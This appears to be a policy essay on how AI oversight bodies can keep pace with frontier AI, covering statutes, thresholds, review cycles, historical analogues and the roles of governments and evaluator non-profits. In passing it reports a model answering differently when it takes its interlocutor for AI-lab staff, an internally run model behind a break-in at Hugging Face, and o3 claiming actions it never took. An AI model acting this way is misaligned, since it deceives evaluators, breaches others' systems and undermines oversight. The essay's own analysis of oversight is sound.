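# Oversight institutions that can keep pace with AI, and the role of specialised non-profits

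## Why AI oversight falls behind, and who carries it out

AI oversight means setting safety rules for the organisations that build artificial intelligence, checking whether they follow them, and acting when they don't. Most of the current debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An oversight body can be public, such as a government office that can fine developers, or private, such as a charity whose researchers test models for dangerous abilities.

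The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute (under an earlier name) in November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up similar bodies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Few people who follow the subject think these bodies are keeping up. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of British MPs, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements and warns that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks".

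### Five jobs

"Oversight" covers five jobs, and an institution can do one well while leaving the rest undone. Setting standards means deciding what developers must do and how much risk is acceptable. Examining means testing models and checking a company's practices. One form of examination is an audit, which uses non-public information to compare a company's claims with stated standards. Licensing means granting or refusing permission, for instance to release a model. Investigating means finding out what happened when something has gone wrong. Enforcing means imposing consequences, such as a fine or an order to stop.

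Car regulation shows how the work of oversight can be divided. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It can also enforce those standards by ordering recalls, but it does not license each new model. American carmakers certify their own designs, whereas European authorities must approve a design before anyone sells it. Both systems produce fairly safe cars.

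Other writers cut the subject up in other ways. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, sorts possible government institutions for AI into coordinators, analysers, developers and investigators. Her scheme starts from what an institution is for. Dividing the work into five jobs has the advantage of showing which legal power each one needs, and therefore where an overseer is short of it. The British committee's ten gaps fall across all five:

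| Job | What the committee found lacking in Britain |
|---|---|
| Setting standards | A definition of harms and acceptable risks; controls on training, containment and use inside companies |
| Examining | Statutory powers of access to models; independent verification of safety claims |
| Licensing | Safety evidence before release; stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |
| Investigating | Mandatory incident reporting; protection for whistleblowers |
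| Enforcing | A power to stop; liability and redress |

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and institutions governing it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant has developed the idea with several co-authors, including the ethicist Wendell Wallach. They argue that procedures and safeguards slow regulators so much that suitable rules are not ready when a new technology starts to affect people. Some outdated rules stay in force, while some new developments are not covered by any rule.

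Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, apply this account to AI and add that legislators often write a law and then leave it alone for five or ten years. Legislators have decent reasons for this, since people need to know what the law is and a stable law is easier to obey. The habit works well for a mature industry but badly for AI.

Reuel and Undheim's main example is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with duties that depended on how risky a system's use was. Software for screening job applicants, for example, would face more duties than a spam filter. Then foundation models came into wide use. These are large models, like the one behind ChatGPT, that other developers adapt to many purposes. Because a foundation model has no single use, it didn't fit the Act's risk tiers, and negotiators had to add a clause to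 cover it before the Act was approved in March 2024. The legislature adapted within about sixteen months of ChatGPT's launch, but it could do so only because the text was still open. Reuel and Undheim think that if foundation models had arrived after enactment, the Act might have been largely ineffective for them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even if parliaments could act overnight, they would still face a difficulty that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it but don't yet know what to change. By the time they know its harmful effects, so much else depends on the technology that changing it has become slow and expensive.

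Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted lead in petrol or city smog. Today the harms are obvious, but changing the car means changing everything that has grown up around it. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets this out as a formal dilemma with a "prediction horn" and a "control horn".

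Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict a technology's effects early, so he worked on how to keep it easy to change later. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage before they undo it. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download is almost impossible to correct, because no one can recall the copies.

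Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, because somebody has to pay for monitoring and for keeping alternatives open. Deciding how much to spend requires a rough idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have budgeted for measuring air pollution from cars. Croy concludes that consequences can be predicted to varying degrees, and that developers should always keep some corrigible options among those they pursue, without insisting that every option be corrigible.

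This seems right, and it makes the situation in AI somewhat better than the one in 1908. Overseers already have a list of harms worth monitoring, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, but they can't be sure the list is complete.

The dilemma also applies to the overseers. Stix points out that institutions are hard to change once they exist, and early choices about them constrain what governments can do later. If legislators design an agency around the AI models of the time, ten years later it may be as entrenched as the industry it oversees.

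### What makes AI a hard case

Regulation has worked better than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds a good deal of success, including in nuclear power and civil aviation. The worst accidents in both industries are rare and have complicated causes, so engineers cannot calculate the risk with much confidence, but control has still worked. Engineers build in several layers of protection, a limited number of competent organisations run the equipment, and hardly anyone disputes that strict control is necessary.

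Frontier AI shares some of these features. A few technically strong companies do most of the work, which ought to make them easier to supervise than millions of motorists. But their designs change too quickly to build up the operating experience that made reactors and airliners better understood, and there is no comparable agreement that strict control is necessary. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which predates today's large language models, names artificial intelligence among the hard cases, as a technology so loosely defined that regulators struggle to draw a boundary around it.

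Three features make the present situation worse. One is the rate of change, which affects overseers' knowledge as well as the law. Reuel and Undheim observe that expert knowledge about these models often goes out of date within months. A regulator could have an excellent law and still rely on outdated tests and on staff who learned the subject on older models.

Another reason oversight falls behind is that AI companies hold most of the expertise and evidence. Universities mostly cannot afford the computing power needed to train and study large models, so the people who understand the newest systems tend to work for the firms that sell them. Outside evaluators, which test a developer's models or review its safety practices independently, have to recruit from the same small pool. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, told Krywko in *Can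 independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If a role has no counterpart, nobody can audit it. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

The evidence can be slippery even when an evaluator gets hold of it. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported an experiment in which they kept the tasks the same and varied whom the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average. With people it took for employees of AI laboratories, though, the model tended to answer more cautiously, after longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person; in newer ones this is no longer visible. Crash-test engineers do not usually have to worry that the car knows who they are.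 (Volkswagen's diesel cars, with software that detected emissions tests, were an exception, and that took deliberate fraud.)

Finally, some of the risk arises before there is any product. Developers run powerful models internally, during training and for their own research, months before customers see them. One such model was behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, argued in September 2026 that testing the final version could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, since it was arguing for placing evaluators like itself inside the companies, but its point about timing still holds. Unlike car regulators, AI overseers miss part of the danger if they wait for the finished product.

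### Whether general law can cope

A serious objection to the worry about pace is that much of the law never mentions a technology, and so does not go out of date when the technology changes. Negligence is the standard example. Someone who owes others a duty of care must behave with reasonable care, and must pay damages if their carelessness causes foreseeable harm. What counts as reasonable changes as knowledge improves, without new legislation.

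The history of the car also supports the objection. In 1916, only eight years after the date Collingridge chose, New York's highest court decided the case of a man whose Buick had collapsed because of a defective wheel. He had bought it from a dealer and had no contract with the manufacturer. The court still held the manufacturer liable in negligence because it should have inspected the wheel, and this ruling did not require anyone to predict the car's social consequences.

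The wider history partly supports this. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, most of the big regulatory successes involved harms that worked in familiar ways, however new the machine was. In the article's words, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table", so familiar legal tools could deal with familiar pollutants. Laws that target a named technology have their own problems. In the article's example, scientists easily got round clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research as their methods advanced. Many AI harms also work in familiar ways. If a company's agent breaks into another firm's servers, the victim has a recognisable loss, and a court knows roughly what to do.

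But negligence law did very little about smog or leaded petrol. General duties work poorly when harm is spread thinly or when nobody yet understands its cause. Smog came from millions of cars, unlike the injury from a broken wheel, which has one victim and one maker, and scientists did not explain smog until the 1950s. General duties also work mostly after the event. Regulation did eventually catch up with dirty cars, but the UCLA article counts this as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay. Lawsuits are little use against harm that is irreversible or too large for the company to pay for.

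A less obvious weakness of negligence law is that it depends on others having already done some of the five jobs. To decide whether a developer took reasonable care, a judge needs to know what careful developers do. Without an agreed audit standard, the judge will most likely rely on whatever the industry currently does. The judge also needs evidence, which the developer holds. Litigation can force a company to hand over documents, but only once someone has a claim, and much internal use of AI will never produce a claimant who knows there is a problem.

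The objection is right about enforcement. General duties work well there, and a legislature would be foolish to replace them with rules about particular model designs. But general duties don't get a model tested before its release, and they supply only part of what setting standards and investigating require, so other bodies have to do the testing and supply the rest.

### The bodies that do it now

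Three of the main oversight bodies belong to governments. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside government, tests leading models before and after release. It has £66 million a year and more than a hundred technical staff. In July 2026 the government broke up the department that housed the institute and moved it to the Cabinet Office, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

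Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST's page on the centre, it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security and helps industry write voluntary standards. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and reports that its officials were recently asked to answer informally to a White House office. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

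The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and is not a separate legal entity. It applies the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it is the only one of the three with statutory powers over developers.

The others are private non-profits. METR, in Berkeley, measures what AI agents can do on their own, especially on long software and research tasks. SecureBio works on biological threats and builds tests of whether models could help someone create one. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, focuses on how audits of frontier developers should work. Transluce, which ran the experiment on what models infer about who they are talking to, is also a non-profit and builds tools for understanding and testing AI systems.

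Apollo Research is the exception because it is no longer a specialised non-profit. It tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits for its owners but has a public purpose written into its charter (Apollo Research, 2026). It also said it was starting a separate team to build safety products, beginning with software for monitoring AI agents. It remains an outside evaluator, but a law that allowed only non-profits to act as examiners would now exclude it.

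## Deciding what the law fixes and what can be revised quickly

A parliament should decide whether developers must accept outside testing, and its decision could hold for decades. But which organisations qualify as testers is a detail that somebody should be able to correct within weeks, as Apollo Research's change of legal form shows. Oversight falls behind AI partly because details like this are written into the part of the law that is hardest to change.

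### Four layers

The rules that govern a developer can sit in four places, from slow to fast:

| Layer | What belongs there | Who changes it | Reasonable pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Duties on developers, the overseer's powers, penalties | The legislature | Years |
| Delegated rules | Thresholds, lists and definitions that decide whom the duties cover | A minister or agency, within limits set by statute | Months to a year |
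| Technical standards | What a competent safety process contains | Standards bodies, or a regulator working with outside experts | About a year |
| Test methods | Tasks, tools and scoring | Evaluators | Weeks to months |

Duties, powers and penalties belong in statute because they are coercive. A company facing a fine is entitled to know that elected legislators authorised it, and a regulator without statutory powers cannot compel a developer that refuses to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute currently has no such powers. These provisions also remain suitable over time, for the same reason that negligence law does.

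Thresholds matter a great deal to the companies near them, but they depend on facts about the technology that change. So the legislature should state the purpose and the limits, and let an agency adjust the number. Test methods go out of date fastest. Once every new model scores near the top of a test, the test no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, and evaluators need to be free to drop it without asking permission.

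When it's unclear whether a provision belongs in statute, it helps to ask what would make it wrong. It belongs there if only a change in public values would, but if a new training technique would, it belongs in rules that can be revised more quickly.

Britain's workplace safety law has worked roughly this way since 1974. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work Act obliges employers to ensure their employees' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", and names no particular machine or chemical. Approved codes of practice supply the detail, and the regulator can revise them with a minister's consent. An employer who departs from a code does not automatically commit an offence, but if prosecuted has to show that it met the duty some other way.

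This is outcome-based regulation, in which the law fixes the result and leaves the means open. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". On paper, that requirement keeps up with new methods without being amended. But as with reasonable care, somebody has to establish what it means in practice, and also whether the developer achieved the outcome. The outcome is harder to check for AI than for workplace safety, where inspectors can count injuries, because the catastrophes the law is meant to prevent haven't happened. An outcome-based duty for AI therefore depends heavily on the standards and tests used to apply it.

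### A number the EU can change but hasn't

The EU uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a rough proxy for capability. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". That puts the model in the class of models with systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware become more efficient.

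The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power the legislature has given it. Article 97 of the Act (*Chapter XI*) sets the conditions. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the new rule and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend that period by three more. Either can also revoke the power. A new threshold could therefore take effect three to six months after the Commission adopted it, or sooner if both institutions said they had no objection.

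Article 51 provides for the Commission to update the threshold "when necessary", so Reuel and Undheim were wrong to criticise the Act for having no such provision. But their suggestion that the law should name criteria that force a review is reasonable, because the current wording leaves the Commission to judge when an update is needed.

At the end of July 2026, the Commission had still not changed the 10^25 threshold. EU policymakers had considered changing it in early 2025 after the success of the Chinese AI app DeepSeek, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. The Commission then listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an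 update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

Part of the difficulty may be that the threshold can be either too high or too low. Reuel and Undheim feared that better algorithms would let capable models stay below it. Bertuzzi described the opposite problem, with tens of models expected to cross it within months. No single number solves both problems. The Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, so the sensible course is probably to raise the threshold and use designation more, although this would require more case-by-case work.

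Statute is supposed to be the slow layer, but the EU amended the AI Act in less than eight months. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and the legislature adopted them as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July 2026. They postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The first group of rules had been due to apply in August 2026. Late technical standards, which ought to be quicker to produce than legislation, held up the statute. The Commission had wanted to tie the start date to the arrival of these standards and other guidance, which was also late.

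Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels mainly gained time. Whether or not that is right, the episode suggests that a looming deadline can speed up revision more than a streamlined procedure does.

### Clauses that force a second look

California's approach differs from the EU's. Its 2025 law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, it requires the state's Department of Technology to assess every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology, and to send recommendations to the legislature.

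California's officials must review the definitions but can't change them, while the Commission can change its threshold but has no deadline for reviewing it. A better arrangement would combine the two, with an annual published assessment followed by a decision from a body that has the power to amend.

The EU does require a yearly review of other parts of the Act, namely its lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The European Commission published the first, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May. Officials consulted the member states and sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents, of which about 30% merited closer analysis. They noted one potential gap in the prohibitions, for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They deferred judgment on most other matters because enforcement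 had not begun and there was little experience to draw on. The incident data stopped at 31 May 2025, almost a year before publication.

Reviews of bigger questions come later. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, which predates the July amendments, the Commission is due to evaluate the AI Office's powers by August 2028, the whole Act by August 2029 and its enforcement by August 2031.

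Codes of practice can set a shorter review cycle. The EU's code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The commitment to revise the code itself is weaker, since Article 56 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, only requires the AI Office to encourage revision where appropriate.

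A sunset clause is harsher, because the rule expires unless the legislature renews it. This guarantees attention but puts good rules at risk along with bad ones. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, was due to expire on 30 September 2025. The protection lapsed for about six weeks because of a budget deadlock in Congress that was unrelated to the law's merits. The AI Act takes a gentler approach to the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, which lasts five years and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Automatic renewal is better for safety duties, because under a sunset clause a company that dislikes a duty only needs to stall its renewal.

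All of these tools depend on new evidence. One source is regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a system under a regulator's supervision. Under the AI Act, the company avoids administrative fines if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The Commission expects sandboxes to reveal gaps in the rules and problems of interpretation. Regulators will probably learn more from them about particular applications, such as a hiring tool, than about frontier models, whose developers do their most sensitive work in-house.

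### How long a rule can wait

A revision trigger is a date, measurement or event that requires a body to review a rule. If the trigger is a date, someone has to choose the interval between reviews, and a simple method can make that choice less arbitrary.

METR measures AI progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If that rate holds, the horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6). Suppose a regulator wants to review a rule before capability has grown by a factor *k*. Setting the growth equal to *k* and solving for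 *t* gives the longest acceptable interval:

*t* = 3.6 × log₂(*k*) months

A regulator that will tolerate one doubling between reviews has to review every 3.6 months, while one that will tolerate tenfold growth can wait about 12 months. A 24-month legislative cycle spans roughly hundredfold growth, which would take the horizon from 27 hours to about 2,700, or more than a year of full-time work. The EU's first annual review used year-old incident data, so it was about a factor of ten behind when it came out.

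The formula assumes that growth stays exponential at the present rate, and nobody knows whether it will. METR's first estimate, in early 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. A legislator who had used that figure would have allowed almost two years for tenfold growth.

The doubling time estimate is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Since the formula uses only the doubling time, the interval for *k* = 10 would stay between about 11 and 13 months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out bias from METR timing more skilled people on the harder tasks.

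A further assumption is that multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty for the models barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost regularly with task length, which is mildly reassuring for today's long horizons.

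The weakest assumption is that software tasks represent whatever the rule is about. The new METR work also included tasks that need judgment, and models did worse on those. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. So the 3.6-month figure is a reasonable guide for rules about cyberattacks or automated AI research, but a poor one for rules about areas such as manipulation.

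Given all this, it would be a mistake to write "12 months" into a statute and leave it there.

It is safer to start a review when the measured horizon has grown tenfold or after a year, whichever comes first. The time limit matters because the measurement could fail, and METR itself warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The interval applies to provisions that depend on what models can do. Those should mostly sit in the lower three layers, so parliaments would not have to legislate every year.

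### Recombinant DNA: rules that loosened as evidence came in

Biologists went through something similar in the 1970s, when they learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on certain experiments, and most did.

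In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume. They agreed that most work could go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk. They also agreed that precautions should be strict at first and ease as knowledge improved. They considered a few experiments too dangerous to do with the facilities of the time.

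The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to sealed facilities. They also required weakened host bacteria for riskier work and banned six classes of experiment. They were not a statute, but laboratories that took NIH money had to follow them or risk losing their grants. Companies followed them voluntarily.

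In 1977, specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also tested the feared scenario by putting DNA from polyoma, a mouse tumour virus, into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from January 1979, two and a half years after issuing them, and loosened them again several times over the next few years. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed no prior federal approval.

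NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee outlasted the original concern by taking on human gene therapy in the 1980s. It reviewed the first proposed trials in public. In 1997 NIH ended the committee's role in approving individual trials, which left approval to the Food and Drug Administration. Two years later an eighteen-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene-therapy trial in Pennsylvania. Later inquiries found that researchers running trials with the same type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to NIH. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's gene-therapy reviews, renamed it and broadened its remit to emerging biotechnology.

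The guidelines could change so fast partly because Congress passed none of the several bills it debated in 1977 and 1978. If it had written the 1976 containment levels into law, every relaxation would have required amending that law. But without legislation, private laboratories remained outside any binding rule.

The Asilomar rules only had to get looser, which suited the scientists they applied to. People who cite Asilomar as a model for AI tend to overlook this. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientific and commercial competition drove the loosening, and that the evidence for it was weaker than its advocates claimed. Even if the evidence did justify the loosening, we can learn little from the case about whether an agency could tighten rules as quickly against the wishes of a rich industry.

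### Planned adaptation

Air pollution regulation is a better test of tightening. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that routinely revise their rules as knowledge improves. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to re-examining the rule from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination.

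One study looked for federal initiatives that gather evidence and use it to revise rules. It started with 32 candidates and kept five. Six of those rejected were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the study found no confirmation that any had been kept. Other programmes changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence but left the rules unchanged. The highway safety agency, for instance, produced a series of studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case where the agency had used them to adjust a rule.

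The most complete success was the national limits on air pollutants, which Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review every five years. For each pollutant, agency scientists summarise the research and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider a new limit. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, timed to inform the coming reviews. As a result, the agency changed what it measured as well as how much it allowed. It first limited all suspended particles, then only those under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5, as studies showed that the small ones do the most harm. The agency often missed its five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits.

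McCray and colleagues asked why such programmes are rare. Officials told them that budgets barely covered writing new rules, let alone revisiting old ones. Changing course can also look weak, and it is awkward to enforce a rule that may soon disappear. More surprisingly, neither industry nor campaigners pushed for reviews. The researchers guess that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that campaigners expect to be outspent each time a rule is reopened.

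For AI, this suggests that a promise to "keep the rules under review" is worth very little. Where planned adaptation took hold, it generally came from outside the agency. A legislature that wants it should set the review date itself, let outsiders go to court when the agency misses it, and fund the research in advance. The funding matters because reviews of the nutrition standards, one of the five successes, went from regular to occasional when their core funding ran out.

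All five programmes also separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided on the rule. In four of them, the National Academy of Sciences, a non-governmental body, did part of the assessment. Specialised non-profits could likewise assess the evidence on AI without having the power to change the law.

### The price in predictability

Companies plan years ahead, and rules that keep changing or are vague make that harder. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act's notion of "systemic risk" builds uncertainty about general-purpose models into the law, as a flexible and uncertain category, rather than resolving it.

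Still, people can live with rules whose content changes if the procedure for changing them is steady. McCray and colleagues point to the Federal Open Market Committee, which regularly reviews the interest rate that drives the cost of bank loans in the United States. Borrowers can't know what the rate will be in two years, but the committee's membership and meeting dates are public. An AI threshold that officials revisited every January, using published criteria and giving a few months' notice of any change, would be similarly tolerable.

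In 2026 the US government acted quickly but inconsistently towards Anthropic. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" for early government access to top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, treats the outcome as de facto licensing. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

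No delegated act could have taken effect in nineteen days, and a government that believes a model is dangerous can't wait three months for objections. But without published criteria, other developers can't tell what would get their models withdrawn or restored, and outside evaluators can't check whether the decision was sound. The next administration could also abandon the practice as quickly as this one adopted it.

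A statute could preserve most of the regulator's speed by letting it suspend a release immediately. The regulator would have to give written reasons within days, and the suspension would lapse after, say, thirty days unless the regulator renewed it in public. Any criterion the regulator used twice would then have to go through the ordinary process for delegated rules.

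## Dividing the work between government, non-profits and companies

To suspend a model's release, a regulator needs evidence that the model is dangerous, but most of the people who could produce that evidence work elsewhere. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to build frontier AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it belong to different groups, and that no structure connects those groups.

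Four criteria help to decide who should do which job: legal authority, expertise, speed, and whether the public can hold the body to account, for instance by voting out the people in charge or challenging them in court. Governments do well on authority and accountability, and companies on expertise and speed. Specialised non-profits have a good deal of expertise and can move quickly, but they have no legal powers and the public does not elect their boards.

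| Job | Legal authority | Expertise | Speed | Public accountability | Who should lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Essential for duties and risk limits, not for technical detail | Mostly in companies and non-profits | About a year for technical detail | High for deciding acceptable risk | Government sets the limits; non-profits and companies draft the detail |
| Examining | Needed only if a developer refuses access | Companies, non-profits, a few government institutes | Weeks to months | Moderate, if examiners publish their methods | Outside evaluators, with government testing where secrets are involved |
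| Licensing | Essential | Can come from examiners | Days to weeks, because a release is waiting | High | Government, using examiners' evidence |
| Investigating | Needed to obtain records and testimony | Spread across all three | Days, before evidence disappears | High | Government, with technical help from non-profits |
| Enforcing | Essential | Mainly legal | Hours for a suspension, months for a fine | Highest | Government |

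Setting standards is the job people most often assign wrongly, because it combines a political decision with a technical one. A parliament can ban the release of any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, but it needs virologists and machine-learning researchers to define what "substantial help" would look like in a test.

Companies don't lead on any of the five jobs, but they still have plenty to do. Only the developer sees a model throughout its training, so its own staff have to run the earliest tests. Rivals can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Relying on a company's own tests for the final decision is risky, because its safety staff may face pressure to approve a model in time for a launch. Some industries police themselves well, as American nuclear operators do through INPO and stockbrokers through FINRA, but a government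 regulator backs each body.

### What only a state can do

Obtaining evidence from unwilling developers is the clearest example of work that needs government. A non-profit can ask a developer for training records but can't force it to provide them. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand documents and to evaluate general-purpose models itself. Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. This combines the experts' ability to check a model with the Commission's legal authority, so the experts don't need powers of their own.

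The state should handle punishment, for the same reason that penalties should be set in statute. Private bodies can expel a member or withdraw a certificate, but this hurts a company only if its customers care about membership or certification.

Secrecy is a less familiar reason for government to do some of this work. To find out whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are right, and that knowledge is classified. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's warheads, began testing an Anthropic model in a classified setting. No non-profit could have done this alone. Intelligence agencies will also share what they know about groups trying to misuse AI with very few outsiders.

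However, a government's powers are weaker abroad, while a good test works in any country. A British regulator, for example, can order a company in Britain to hand over its records more easily than a company in California.

### What a specialised non-profit can do

Non-profits are well suited to building tests. In April 2025 SecureBio and several partners published a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of questions chosen to fit their specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Several developers have since used the questions in their safety testing.

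Non-profits also examine developers. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its own model would sabotage the company's work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count this review among the first real audits of a frontier developer. They place it at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, where the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust.

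Evaluators have also begun to write standards for their own work. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, issued AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Transluce's *Governance* page also lists an open letter of September 2026 that calls on all frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators. Neither document is binding, but a legislature could use AEF-1 as a starting point for defining "independent evaluation".

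Rival companies are often wary of meeting to agree on common rules, partly because of competition law, and a neutral host makes such meetings easier. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that asked for a law requiring suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a general policy think tank, helped organise the letter, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

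Non-profits may also be freer to publish findings that people in power don't want to hear. On the day OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Transluce published evidence that a pre-release version often claimed to have taken actions it had not, such as running code on a laptop. A government institute that relies on voluntary agreements with developers might hesitate to publish such findings, and its minister might hesitate more. Non-profits that want access to future models also have a reason to avoid offending developers, so the difference is one of degree.

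### The argument for private auditors under public rules

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for leaving most examination to private bodies, whether charities or businesses. They first argue that an auditor of frontier AI needs deep specialist knowledge and long access to confidential material, and that the systems keep changing. Most governments struggle to hire and keep the right people, and struggle again when a new kind of model arrives.

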